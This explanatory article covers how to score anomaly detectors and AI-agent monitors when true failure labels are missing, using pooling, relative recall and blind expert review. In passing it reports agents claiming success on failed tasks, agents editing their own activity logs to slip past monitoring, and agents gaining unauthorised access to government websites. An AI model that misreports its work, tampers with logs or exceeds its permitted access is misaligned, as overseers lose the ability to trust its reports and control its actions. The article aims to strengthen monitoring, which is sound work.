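# Evaluating anomaly detectors and AI monitors without true labels

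## Why the true failures are missing and what stands in for them

An anomaly detector scores each case in a set by how abnormal it looks, or simply labels it normal or abnormal. The cases can be card payments, machine parts, hospital records or conversations with a chatbot. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Most detectors apply this definition directly by building a model of the normal cases and scoring each new case by how badly it fits the model. This approach doesn't require examples of abnormal cases, which are usually unavailable.

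A monitor is a detector that watches a deployed AI system and flags cases for review or action. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with some independence. After each session ends, another language model reads it, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026).

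A failure is a case that the monitor should flag, whether or not anyone learns of it, and the true label of a case is whether it was a failure. Failures and anomalies only partly overlap, because an odd transcript can be harmless and a failure can look ordinary. For example, Ruff and colleagues point out that a picture of a dog can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a picture of a cat than pictures of some cat breeds are to each other.

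There is little evidence that monitors find failures. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. One reason, surely among several, is that scoring a monitor in live use requires knowing which cases were failures, and evaluators normally don't know this.

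### Three invented monitors and how to score them

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work and runs three monitors over them, A, B and C. Each monitor flags 90 transcripts, which is as many as the reviewers can take from it. Exactly 100 transcripts are failures. Nobody at the company knows which ones, or even that there are 100. Only the reader can see this table:

| Monitors that flag the transcript | Failures | Harmless transcripts |
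|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24 | 0 |
| A and B only | 16 | 20 |
| A and C only | 4 | 0 |
| B and C only | 2 | 0 |
| A only | 16 | 10 |
| B only | 8 | 20 |
| C only | 25 | 35 |
| None | 5 | 9,815 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of failures that a detector flags. Monitor A flags 60 of the 100 failures, so its recall is 60%. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are failures. Of A's 90 flags, 60 are failures, so its precision is 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. A flags 30 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so its false-alarm rate is 0.3%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are failures, which here is 1%.

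| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 60% | 67% | 0.30% |
| C | 55 | 35 | 55% | 61% | 0.35% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50% | 56% | 0.40% |

So the true ranking is A, C, B on every measure. A and B overlap a lot, sharing 40 caught failures and 20 false alarms. C catches 25 failures that neither A nor B catches, and it shares none of its false alarms with them.

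Plain accuracy, the share of cases that a detector gets right, is nearly useless at this prevalence, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Precision changes with prevalence even when the detector stays the same. If only 10 of the company's 10,000 transcripts were failures, A with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 6 and raise about 30 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 67% to about 17%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore watch for deterioration in recall and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), which a change in prevalence alone does not affect. But recall can be undefined when failures are rare. A random batch of 100 of the company's transcripts has a better than one in three chance of containing no failures, and recall is then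 zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria report no value in that case, whereas common software defaults put in a 0 or a 1.

Many detectors give scores instead of flags, so their recall and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn failure scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless case, counting a tie as half. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

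AUROC ignores prevalence, which makes it stable but also makes detectors look somewhat better than they are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that readers can draw the wrong conclusion from ROC plots when harmless cases far outnumber the rest. A detector with 90% recall at a 2% false-alarm rate sits close to the ideal corner of the plot. On the company's transcripts, it would produce 90 catches and 198 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its flags would waste a reviewer's time. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) raises a different objection, that researchers evaluate scores while practitioners need decisions. Somebody has to choose where to stop reading the ranked list, and the number of available staff often determines this, as with the 90 flags here.

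All of these measures assume that true labels are available, but even with labels, the resulting ranking of detectors may not be useful. Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, built a deliberately crude detector that only counts how many features of a case have extreme values, so it cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. Averaged over the labelled datasets of a widely used benchmark, it still ranked second of five methods, with no statistically significant difference from the others.

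### Why the labels are missing

Rarity is the first difficulty because it makes all the others worse. A reviewer who samples the company's transcripts at random has to read about 100 to find one failure. Finding 50 failures this way means reading about 5,000 transcripts, which takes over 400 hours of expert time at five minutes each. Olteanu and colleagues give the same reason for the shortage of labelled datasets in anomaly detection generally. The failures a reviewer does find may not represent the rest, since anomalies are often quite different from one another.

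Many failures also produce no crash or other obvious sign. A machine-learning system can stay online and return technically valid responses while their content gets worse. AI agents also report on their own work, and those reports can be wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the end state of the test environment across 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. In the domains where only the agent can act on the environment, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed. In a telecom domain where the simulated user can also act, the figure was 3%, so the rate depends heavily on the setting. Operators of deployed agents often lack the benchmark's automatic check of the end state and have little to go on besides the agent's own report.

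Failures can go unnoticed even when a system has many automatic checks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent through eight weeks of continuous use, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks in place. The study documents 22 incidents and at least 28 occurrences of one pattern, in which an error signal never reached a human in a form anyone could act on. The log includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot show how many were missed.

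Other labels arrive, but late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real fraud-detection system, the bank had blocked only 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period" and notes that it can last months or years in clinical settings. Monitoring the inputs in the meantime helps only partly. In Solozobov's simulations on about 590,000 card transactions, indirect indicators detected every shift that altered the inputs but missed the one where the inputs looked the same and their relation to fraud had changed.

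Delay affects precision and recall differently. Suppose the company learns of failures at the same pace as the card fraud, so that it knows about 30 of the 100 after one day. If A's flags don't affect which failures surface, A caught about 18 of those 30. Its other 42 catches look like false alarms, so its precision appears to be 20% instead of 67%. Its recall, 18 out of 30, is still correct at 60%. But flags often do affect which failures surface, because people investigate what a monitor flags. If half of A's 60 catches surface on the first day, but only a tenth of the 40 failures it missed, A appears to have caught 30 of 34 failures, a recall of 88%.

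*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) gives a real example of the precision error. Its fraud detector flagged users who were not yet on the list of confirmed fraudsters. The platform recorded many of their bans only under later fraud cases, so a score computed on the day of the flag would have counted correct alarms as mistakes. Prati and de Faria try to correct such scores by using the model's own estimated probabilities in place of each missing label until the label arrives. This recovers recall on some of their real datasets but only partly corrects precision. It also requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, which is close to what the evaluator is trying to find out.

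Some failures are caused by people who want to keep them hidden. In the data behind *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), regulators exposed only 30% of corporate frauds in the year they happened. The paper finds that just 2.2% were still undetected after eight years, so it treats a company with a clean record for eight years as honest. That is probably optimistic, because the paper measures the delay from the violation to the regulator's announcement, so its figures leave out any fraud that no regulator ever announced.

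Something similar can happen with AI agents, whether or not we attribute intent to them. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* quotes Chetan Arora of Monash University, who lists an agent editing its own activity logs among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss, along with slow, persistent attempts and coordination between several agents. Recovering true labels afterwards can be expensive. The same article reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites, it was reviewing vast quantities of old data to establish the extent of the breaches, reportedly at more than $500,000 a day.

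Finally, acting on an alarm can destroy the evidence that it was correct. In a hospital, for example, a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, clinicians give preventive treatment, the patient stays well, and the record shows what looks like a false alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) add in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that leaving out treated patients does not solve the problem, because untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk. The effect also grows as clinicians come to trust the model, which *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) illustrates with predictions of hospital readmission.

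If the company let A halt every session it flagged, and then counted as failures only the sessions that ended in damage, the 60 failures A caught would do no damage and would not be counted. Only the 40 failures A missed would count, so A would score zero on both recall and precision. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that without data on the interventions, such evaluations either estimate nothing meaningful, rely on strong assumptions, or give only best-case bounds. Monitors of AI agents have an advantage over hospital models here because the transcript of a blocked attempt still shows the attempt, so a reviewer can label it later if "failure" means the attempt rather than the damage.

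Sometimes an earlier decision determines who gets a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to work on "verification bias" in medicine by Begg and Greenes in 1983 and on "selective labels" in machine learning by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. Even if those labels are all correct, they misrepresent the applicants it turned away.

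### Surrogate labels

An evaluator who cannot wait for the truth needs a surrogate label, a substitute for the true label. The cases and surrogate labels against which detectors are scored make up the reference set. Surrogate labels come from a handful of places:

- Experts read the cases and decide.
- The detectors vote, and a case that enough of them flag counts as a failure.
- A statistical model treats the true label as an unknown and estimates it, along with each detector's accuracy, from the pattern of agreement among the detectors.
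- A language model reads the cases in place of the experts; in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), one such labeller had an accuracy of 81.56% against the ground truth.
- Staff report failures that they come across in their ordinary work.
- The evaluator plants failures and counts how many each detector finds, as when researchers deliberately change some of a dataset's labels, a practice that *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) puts down to the expense of human judges.

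Real projects combine these stand-ins. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) starts with faults that its makers injected into software systems. Anomaly detectors then extract candidate evidence, three engineers independently confirm or revise it, and a senior engineer settles disagreements. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) is more cautious. The researchers use agreement among six or more detectors only to decide which images an expert should look at first, and they explicitly decline to treat it as a label.

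A surrogate can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines detectors of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Benchmarks for these detectors often label an answer by comparing it with a stored reference answer, but matching the reference is not the same as being true. For agents, the problem can start earlier, if nobody has written down what the agent may do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express, and labels depend on that boundary just as much.

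The worst surrogate for comparing detectors is the circular label, which depends on the output of a detector it is used to score. Medical researchers call the resulting error incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* explains it with a hand x-ray. Researchers test whether the x-ray predicts which finger fractures will need surgery by checking it against the surgeons' decisions, but the surgeons looked at the x-ray when they decided, so it appears more accurate than it is. In the police studies that the article criticises, a field sobriety test was both the test under study and part of the proof that a person was impaired.

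In an extreme case, the company could trust A and use its 90 flags as the labels. A would then score 100% on recall and precision, which is obviously meaningless, but the scores for B and C are easier to mistake for real results. B shares 60 of its 90 flags with A and scores 67% on both measures, while C shares 28 and scores 31%. B therefore seems about twice as good as C, although C is the better monitor. This happens because the 20 false alarms that B shares with A are counted as correct, and 25 real failures that only C found are counted as false alarms.

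An imperfect reference set can therefore still be good enough for ranking. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests could stay fairly close to the truth despite errors in the reference. The bias became strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. Odds ratios, however, were biased even without any correlation. Correlated errors can also arise without copying. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of them when developers have trained or tuned a system on signals from the same language model that later judges it.

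An analyst also can't count on removing the dependence afterwards. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of studies in which the reference diagnosis may have included the sign being tested, concludes that no statistical adjustment across the studies can restore the missing independence. It would be better for the company to have people read the transcripts and judge for themselves. But they can't read 10,000, and if they read only the transcripts the monitors flagged, they won't see any failures the monitors missed.

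## Choosing which cases to review from the detectors' alarms

Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same problem. To say what share of the relevant documents a system found, someone has to know which documents are relevant, and that means reading the whole collection for every query. In the 1960s evaluators did read everything, because their collections were small. Later evaluators turned to pooling, in which people read only the documents that at least one competing system has picked out. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of workshops that began in 1992, was the first to do this on a large scale. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

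1. Each participating system ranks the documents in the collection for a given topic.
2. The organisers take the top documents from every ranking, traditionally the first 100.
3. They merge these lists and remove duplicates. The merged list is the pool.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and decides whether it is relevant.
5. The organisers treat all the other documents as irrelevant and score the systems.

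For monitors, the pool is the set of cases sent to review because at least one contributing monitor flagged them. Cases that no reviewer has looked at are unjudged, and step 5 labels them all harmless. Some of these labels are expected to be wrong, but evaluators hope that the pool contains enough of the failures, and a varied enough selection of them, that the errors do little harm to any monitor's score. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European counterpart of TREC, call a test collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not.

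### Scoring a monitor that did not contribute

Suppose the company pools the flags of A and B because it doesn't have C yet. Together, A and B flag 120 different transcripts, which take ten hours to read at five minutes each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they find 70 failures. A caught 60 and B caught 50, so their recalls appear to be 86% and 71%.

The company then scores a new detector, C, against the same reference set. C caught 30 of the 70 known failures, so its recall appears to be 43%. It also flagged 60 transcripts that nobody has read. The company counts all 60 as false alarms, although 25 of them are failures, so C's precision appears to be 33% and it ranks last on both measures.

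Reading those 60 transcripts takes another five hours and brings the number of known failures to 95:

| Monitor | Recall, pool of A and B | Precision, pool of A and B | Recall, pool of all three | Precision, pool of all three | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 67% | 63% | 67% | 60% |
| B | 71% | 56% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| C | 43% | 33% | 58% | 61% | 55% |

The true order, A, C, B, returns. All three recalls are still about three points too high, because five failures escaped every monitor.

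A and B each lost around 20 points of recall when C's flags were added to the pool, although neither monitor had changed. Recall measured on a pool therefore depends on which other monitors contributed flags, and figures from different pools aren't comparable. If the company had read in one report that B's recall was 71% and in another that C's was 58%, it would have kept the wrong monitor.

### Relative recall

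Some of the results from the first pool were correct. A's and B's precision didn't change when C joined, because calculating a monitor's precision only requires reading its own flags. The ratio of their recalls, called their relative recall, didn't change either. If N is the unknown number of failures, A's recall is 60/N and B's is 50/N, so N cancels and the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. The company can therefore say that A catches 1.2 times as many failures as B without knowing whether N is 70, 95 or 100. The ratio of their false-alarm rates can be calculated the same way, as 30/40, or 0.75.

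Medical researchers rely on this when they compare screening tests for cancer. The definitive test is often a biopsy, which doctors won't perform on thousands of people who show no sign of disease. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare the situation to a case-control study, from which researchers can estimate how much an exposure raises the risk of a disease but not how common the disease is among the people exposed. Similarly, when doctors follow up only the people who screen positive, researchers can estimate the relative accuracy of two tests but not their absolute accuracy. Pepe and Alonzo's method can also show what affects the comparison, for example whether the advantage of one cervical screening test over another depends on the grade of the tumour.

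*A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls the basic design "paired screen-positive". Everyone takes both tests, and anyone who is positive on either gets the definitive test. The paper's example, a comparison of two cervical smear tests, could not use this design. It is easier to use with monitors, since any number of them can read the same transcript.

The ratio is only correct if reviewers read every flag from both monitors. Suppose they read all of A's flags but run out of time halfway through the 30 transcripts that only B flagged. On average, they would find five of the ten failures there, so B would appear to have 45 catches, and the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.33. The reviewers' judgments also have to be right. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* examines how errors in the definitive test, here the reviewers' judgment,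 affect such comparisons, and how many people a study needs when it verifies only the positives.

Relative recall also doesn't measure how well either monitor performs on its own. If the company's transcripts contained 1,000 failures instead of 100, and the monitors had caught the same ones, A's recall would be 6% and B's 5%. The ratio would still be 1.2, which is enough to choose between A and B but not to decide whether to rely on A.

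### The leave-one-out test

An evaluator who has only the pool can still estimate how much lower a new detector would score because it didn't contribute to the pool. In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) studied TREC's pools with a test that treats each contributor in turn as a newcomer. The evaluator removes from the reference set the failures that only that contributor added, scores the contributor again, and compares the two scores. Search researchers call this the "leave out uniques" test.

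In the company's pool of three, 16 failures are there only because A flagged them, 8 only because of B, and 25 only because of C. Removing the failures that only one monitor flagged lowers that monitor's measured recall from 63% to 56% for A, from 53% to 48% for B, and from 58% to 43% for C. Leaving a monitor out of the pool distorts the ranking more than these drops suggest. Against a pool built from B and C alone, A catches 44 of the known failures, B catches 50 and C catches 55, so A, the best monitor, finishes last. B or C also finishes last if it is the one left out.

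TREC's pools did much better on this test. Buckley and colleagues compile the results for several TREC collections. The figures below are the average percentage of its score that a contributor loses. Those after TREC-5 come from a stricter version of the test, which removes everything that only one research group contributed, because systems from the same group tend to find the same documents.

| Collection | Average loss of score |
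|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 2.2% |
| TREC-5 | 0.5% |
| TREC-8, main collection | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web pages | 1.1% |
| TREC-8, cross-language | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001, cross-language | 8.0% |
| TREC 2004, 25 million web pages | 9.6% |
| TREC 2005, 25 million web pages | 3.9% |

Losses of one or two percent are no larger than the changes from using different assessors or topics, so researchers considered those collections safe for evaluating new systems. They were more cautious about the cross-language collections, where few groups had taken part in some languages. The company's monitors lose 12%, 8% and 26% of their measured recall. The comparison is rough because TREC uses a different score, but three contributors are clearly far fewer than one would like.

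Zobel concluded that the systems' relative performance appeared reliable even though many relevant documents were probably still missing and recall was overestimated. Both can be true if the missing documents affected all systems about equally. According to NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, researchers who looked for more relevant documents found them spread roughly evenly across systems, though heavily concentrated in certain topics. The company's first pool did badly because its missing failures were not spread evenly. C had caught 25 of the 30 failures outside the pool of A and B.

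### When the pool is too small or too uniform

One of Chris Buckley's own search runs (a run is one system's rankings for all the topics) showed how TREC's pools could fail. In 2005 the organisers built the AQUAINT collection from about a million news articles and 50 topics. The pool combined the top 55 documents per topic from each of 50 runs. Most systems searched for the words in the topic's title. Buckley's system instead searched for 250 terms that appeared often in articles from an older collection that assessors had already judged relevant to the same topic.

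His run scored only slightly above the median on mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the ranking. But about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Without them in the pool, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of nearly a quarter. The next largest loss was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%.

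Buckley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collection. A larger collection has more documents that contain the title words, and in a large enough collection these documents fill all 55 places, leaving no room for relevant documents that use different words. To check this, they compared AQUAINT with the older collection, which was about half the size and used the same topics. An average title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT and 59% of those in the older collection, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics.

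Pools therefore have to be deeper for larger collections, but reviewers usually don't have more time to read them. If the company's traffic grew tenfold and reviewers could still read only 90 flags per monitor, the most blatant kind of failure might take up all 90.

The leave-one-out test can miss this problem. The organisers had expected pooling to fail on the collections of 25 million web pages, but the test on the 2005 collection was fairly reassuring, with an average loss of 3.9%. However, nearly all the runs had searched for title words, so none of them could reveal what the others were missing. Buckley and colleagues think these collections are probably biased, but admit the evidence is circumstantial because nobody submitted a run of a different kind.

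The company's first pool has the same weakness. If the company runs the test on A and B alone, A's recall falls from 86% to 80% and B's from 71% to 67%. From these small drops, the company couldn't tell that a monitor like C would rank last when it should rank second. The test can only measure how much the contributors differ from one another, and A and B both caught the same 40 failures.

It helps to look for failures by a different method. For an older collection of 250,000 web pages, Buckley and colleagues built a new run like the one that had exposed the problem with AQUAINT, and an assessor read the first 15 unjudged documents it returned for each topic. They found fewer than one new relevant document per topic, which is decent evidence that the original pool was deep enough. A large share of relevant documents in a pool is a warning sign, since it suggests the assessors stopped while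 there were still plenty to find. The share was 5–6% in the older news collections, 17% in AQUAINT and 18–23% in the two very large collections.

### What to do with unjudged flags

If reviewers make no mistakes, counting unread flags as false alarms can lower the score of a monitor that didn't contribute to the pool, but can't raise it. So if C had beaten A and B on the pool built from their flags, the company could have believed the result. Buckley and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend published claims that a new search method beat older ones on a biased collection. They expect the bias to do harm by making good new methods look no better than the old ones, so that researchers may drop them.

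Leaving unread flags out of the calculation can be just as wrong. C, the new detector, shares no false alarms with A or B, so all 30 of its flags that reviewers have read are real failures. Its precision would be calculated as 100%, when it is actually 61%. Search researchers designed a measure called bpref for incomplete judgments. On the collections of 25 million web pages, it ranked the systems almost exactly as the usual score did, so it did not reveal the bias that Buckley and colleagues suspect there. The cases reviewers have read are not a random selection, and no formula that uses only those cases can correct for this.

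A more careful evaluator would work out the range of C's possible catches, from 30 if none of its 60 unread flags is a failure to 90 if all of them are. C overtakes B if more than 20 of the 60 are failures, and A if more than 30 are. The company can do this arithmetic before anyone reads more flags, and it shows that the ranking depends on the unread ones.

Reading a random 12 of the 60 would take an hour and turn up about five failures on average, which suggests 25 in all and a place between A and B. But a sample that small could easily contain three failures or seven, which would suggest 15 or 35. Because the gap is so narrow, the company should spend the five hours to read all 60.

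### Spending a fixed review budget

When reviewers can't read every flag, someone has to choose which ones they read. Cormack and colleagues proposed "move-to-front" pooling in 1998. The assessor reads the next document from the system with the highest priority. That system moves to the front if the document is relevant and loses priority if it isn't. Buckley and colleagues estimate that, if assessors read as many documents as a pool 50 documents deep requires, this method would find 79% of the relevant documents in TREC's official pool while assessors read 48% of the irrelevant ones. TREC could then go about twice as deep for the same effort, though Buckley and colleagues still consider this too little for very large collections.

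This is an efficient way to collect failures, but it makes comparisons between monitors less reliable. Reviewers read a larger share of the flags from monitors that start well, which breaks the condition that makes relative recall correct. Zobel argued that his own pooling strategy finds many more relevant documents for the same effort without compromising fairness, but NIST's summary says that the need for unbiased judgments counts against the newer pooling schemes. A company that wants both examples of failures and a ranking of monitors is probably safest reading the same share of every monitor's flags first, then using any remaining time to look for more failures.

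The main alternative is to review a random sample of cases. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes a 2006 TREC trial in which assessors judged both a pool and a deep random sample to separate the effect of having few judgments from the effect of having biased ones. The systems ranked somewhat differently under the two sets of judgments. Random samples can also include failures that no monitor flagged, which cannot be found by reordering the flagged cases.

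The easiest way to improve the pool may be to add a contributor that works differently from the others. B's flags add only 30 transcripts to A's, 10 of them failures, while C's add 62, 27 of them failures. But variety alone doesn't prevent bias. AQUAINT's pool was biased even though it was more varied than most, with many runs that involved human searchers. That variety is how researchers discovered the bias.

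### A pool of chatbot errors

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested detectors of factual errors, including a language model. For this they built MDHJudgments, a dataset of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Three chatbots wrote the answers, and for 140 of them the researchers told the chatbot to include an error. The researchers split each answer into sections at the line breaks.

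Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then read the answers and marked the sections that contained errors. Most answers had two to eight of these first-pass annotators. Their labels cover 1,741 sections that all the annotators agreed made some factual claim. They also agreed on whether 1,339 of these sections contained an error, and judged that only six did.

GPT-5 read the sections too, under instructions to report an error only if it was very confident. The researchers then put together a pool of 834 sections for further review, or adjudication:

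| Why the section entered the pool | Sections |
|---|---|
| The annotators disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The researchers had asked for an error, and neither the annotators nor GPT-5 found one | 35 |
| The annotators reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups judged the whole pool separately. Medical experts relied mostly on what they already knew and confirmed errors in 692 sections. Fact-checkers looked for published evidence and confirmed errors in 596. Both groups could read the comments that the annotators and GPT-5 had left, which may have swayed them.

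This gave Cecil and Freedman three possible reference sets. The first contains only the 1,339 sections on which the annotators agreed. The second adds the medical experts' decisions to the first, for a total of 1,730 sections. The third adds the fact-checkers' decisions to the first instead, for a total of 1,688. The second and third sets each leave out sections on which two of the set's adjudicators disagreed.

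Against the first set, GPT-5 found five of the six errors, a recall of 83%, but its precision was 2%. Anyone using only this set would conclude that GPT-5 raises far too many false alarms to be usable. The annotators scored perfectly against it only because the labels were their own. Against the other two sets, GPT-5's precision rose to 90%, and a typical annotator found only about a fifth of the known errors.

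The researchers also tested detectors that had not contributed to the pool. They ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and ran Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. The table gives the median of each set of nine runs:

| Detector | Precision, with medical experts | Recall, with medical experts | Precision, with fact-checkers | Recall, with fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator (contributed) | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
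| GPT-5, original run (contributed) | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

The new GPT-5 runs are the most informative part of the study because they used the same model and prompt as the original run, so there is no reason to expect them to be worse at finding errors. Yet all nine had lower precision and recall than the original against both reference sets. The gap, eight or nine points of precision and four to six of recall, is close to a direct measurement of what a detector gains by contributing to the pool. None of the nine came near the original run's precision, which makes it less likely that the original was just lucky.

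The lost precision comes from unjudged cases. If the annotators and the original run all passed a section, no adjudicator looked at it and the reference set lists it as error-free, so any error a new run reports there counts as a false alarm. Adjudicators upheld most of the original run's reports, so some of these apparent false alarms are very likely real errors.

The new GPT-5 runs tend to report the same errors as the GPT-5 run that helped build the pool, so their recall, which is eight or nine points above Gemini's, doesn't show that Gemini is the weaker detector. B similarly looked good when the company used A's flags as labels. Cecil and Freedman make the same point and don't rank the two models. Their comparison with human annotators is more secure, because the pool is biased against runs that didn't help build it, and even in such runs both models found roughly three times as many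 of the known errors as a single annotator did.

To see whether other datasets also miss errors, the researchers applied the method to MedExpert, an existing collection of medical chatbot answers labelled by experts. Among the sections they reviewed, GPT-5 flagged errors in 65 for which MedExpert records none, and medical experts confirmed 51 of these (78%). Some of the difference comes from using a broader definition of error than MedExpert's annotators did, and the researchers say their test isn't an audit of that dataset.

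Pooling alarms also doesn't resolve disagreements about what counts as an error. The medical experts and the fact-checkers read the same 834 sections, and GPT-5's original run had a recall of 71% by one group's labels and 80% by the other's. That nine-point difference is larger than the four to six points of recall GPT-5 gained by contributing to the pool.

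## Having experts decide the labels

Cecil and Freedman's two groups of reviewers may have disagreed because they relied on different kinds of evidence. A company that asks people to label its transcripts has to decide what they get to see and how they should judge it before they start reading, and what happens when they disagree.

### The review procedure

The company should first write down what counts as a failure, so that reviewers all use the same definition. Otherwise, if an agent deletes a file without permission and then restores it, one reviewer might call that a failure while another might not.

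*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) reports a case in which one person's labelling mistakes lowered a detector's estimated recall. Language-model agents worked on arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls. One detector looks for "quiet replacements", in which the agent carries on with the correct value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Two people judged 60 calculator errors without seeing the detector's flags, and agreed on only 24 of the 42 that both could decide. One of them had counted eight cases as quiet replacements even though the agent repeated the calculation. The detector's estimated recall against this person's labels was 50%, but rose to 83% when those eight cases were removed.

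The definition should also come before the results. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that when no standard exists and experts have to construct one, they do so independently of the new medical test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Someone at the company who has already looked through A's flags could easily write a definition that fits them.

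The reviewers then work blind: they don't know which monitor, if any, flagged a transcript. This keeps them from relying on a monitor's output when they are unsure. The company has to remove the flags, scores and explanations and shuffle the transcripts. Even then, a session that a monitor halted may end abruptly, which can reveal that it was flagged.

Hiding the flags achieves little if every transcript in the queue was flagged. Reviewers who know this will expect failures and probably find too many. The company should mix in transcripts that no monitor flagged, as Adeniji and colleagues did when they shuffled 30 flagged events with 30 unflagged ones. Reviewing 60 unflagged transcripts in addition to the 180 that A, B and C flagged would take five more hours. It would also provide a rough check on the reviewers. Nearly all 60 are harmless, so a reviewer who marks three of them as failures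 is probably mislabelling about 5% of harmless transcripts.

At least two reviewers should read each transcript without conferring, so that one person's mistake shows up as a disagreement instead of going unnoticed into the reference set. A third person, the adjudicator, settles the disagreements, also without seeing the flags. The disputed transcripts should stay in the set because they tend to be the difficult ones, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

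Finally, reviewers need to be able to answer "undecidable". A transcript may not show whether the user gave permission for an action, and a forced answer would put a guess into the reference set. One of Adeniji and colleagues' two annotators left 13 of the 60 events undecided, and the other left 5. The company shouldn't discard such cases. For medical tests that sometimes return an unclear result, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. The company can do the same with undecided labels. Suppose the reviewers can't decide whether eight of the cases that only C flagged are failures. C has 55 catches if the company counts them as failures and 47 if it doesn't, while B has 50 either way. The company can't say whether B or C is better without more information about those eight cases.

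### When reviewers make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the company's reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that a reviewer recognises 80% of failures and clears 95% of harmless transcripts. Whether this is accurate enough depends heavily on which transcripts the reviewer reads.

In a random sample, only 1% of the transcripts are failures. For every 10,000 transcripts, the reviewer correctly labels 80 of the 100 failures, but also labels 5% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts as failures, which is 495. Of the 575 failure labels, 80, or 14%, are correct. A perfect monitor, which flags all 100 failures and nothing else, would flag only those 80 of the 575 transcripts labeled as failures, so its recall would appear to be 14%.

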